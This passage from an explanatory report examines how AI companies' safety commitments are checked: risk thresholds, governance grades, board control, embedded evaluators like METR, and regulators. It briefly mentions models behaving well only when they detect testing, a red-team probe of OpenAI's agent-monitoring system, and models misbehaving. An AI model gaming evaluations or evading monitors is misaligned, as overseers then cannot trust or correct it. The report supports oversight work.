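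A company can improve or weaken its framework by rewriting it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in August 2026. The new threshold for novel biological weapons depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He thinks this is a reasonable main worry but is concerned about ignoring other routes. He also expects companies to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. They may be right each time that the model is harmless, but whoever makes that judgement has the same reasons to carry on that the threshold was meant to guard against.

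The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

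The companies neither chose nor paid the seven experts who gave the grades. But the experts had to work from public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer. The experts are also independent of the companies but not necessarily neutral, since several are prominent campaigners on the dangers of AI.

### Who can say no inside the company

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews risks, but the company's leaders can override it. The institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes.

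Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and the trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. Such a board could in principle dismiss a chief executive who ignored a danger. However, a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all other matters, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, a Fortune article of October 2026. The founders keep that control as long as at least three of them remain in the holding company. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

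This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners for profit. It offers less protection against a sincere mistake by the founders, who have the strongest reasons to believe in the company's mission. Only the trust could correct that mistake, and it would have to act through directors who get much of their information from the company's executives. Having the trust in place did not stop Anthropic from giving up its commitment to pause, though the trustees may have had good reasons to accept the change.

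### The five conditions compared

| Check | Who selects the reviewer? | Who pays? | What access? | Who publishes? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Like an employee's | METR, after redactions | Only Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models and tests | Transluce, after redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Only OpenAI, including its board committee |
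| Auditors under the accord | The company | Usually the company | Varies by agreement | Varies by agreement | Only the company |
| A company's own safety team | The company | The company | Potentially full | The company | Usually its leaders |
| AI Safety Index | The institute | The institute | Public documents and a voluntary survey | The institute | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | The state | The state | Frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers | Mostly the company | Nobody; the state can seek fines |
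| EU AI Act | The Commission | The EU | Documents and tests on demand | The Commission | The Commission |

The law could give an evaluator like METR the protection it lacks by having a regulator assign and pay it, as in the Gujarat experiment. The company could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator would still work inside the company.

### The companies' case

Anthropic argues that useful evaluators need rare expertise. For instance, they have to know that a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. An official who picked evaluators from a general list of auditors might well choose people who would miss this.

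The companies also need to protect secrets that could help criminals or help competitors build dangerous models sooner. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but such incidents give companies a reason to limit what information evaluators can take with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, vetting them and making them wait before they join a competitor, none of which requires the company to control what the evaluators conclude.

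OpenAI also argues that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Anthropic's arrangement with METR makes this more believable, since it grew from one person for three weeks in March to six people in October, with no fixed end date. But Altman had promised employee-like access from the start, so it is fair to ask when OpenAI will provide it.

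Even if governments chose every evaluator, AI safety would still be hard to evaluate. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies make few standardised, verifiable claims about safety, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and get a reading, but an AI evaluator mostly has to weigh incomplete evidence, and a second evaluator with the same evidence might honestly disagree.

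### Access that a company can withdraw

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

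Revocable access can affect evaluators even if nobody threatens them. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR expects to write eight more reports on Anthropic, and that a harsh sentence would raise the chance of losing access by 20 percentage points. If METR included the sentence, it would write 1.6 fewer reports on average. A well-meaning evaluator could sincerely decide that softer wording serves the public better, and its good purpose would give it a respectable reason to keep quiet. Critics fear the same kind of reasoning in the companies.

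METR's conduct so far counts against this worry. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and the company gave it more access afterwards. In November it contradicted Anthropic on whether the company's models might have crossed a threshold. But readers can't tell from those reports what METR chose to leave out, and it hasn't yet had to say that a model was too dangerous to release. METR will be under the most pressure if that happens, because the company will have the most to lose.

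### Decisions that a check has changed

METR's review of the February report led to a correction, and METR said it expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines they had discussed. METR's November findings may also have influenced what Anthropic told investors a few days later about its threshold for faster AI research. Neither review stopped the company from releasing a model.

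Evaluators have also found faults that companies could then fix. After METR's visit to Anthropic in March, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They too found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. This is good evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss, even at companies with large safety teams.

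In the best-known decision to hold back a model, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Those decisions show that internal checks can work, though sometimes only after something has gone wrong.

In June 2026, within days of the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model in a similar way, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used its export-control powers, which exist to keep technology from foreign rivals. It had the authority to stop a release, which METR lacks, but it was not enforcing an evaluator's finding that a company had underestimated a risk.
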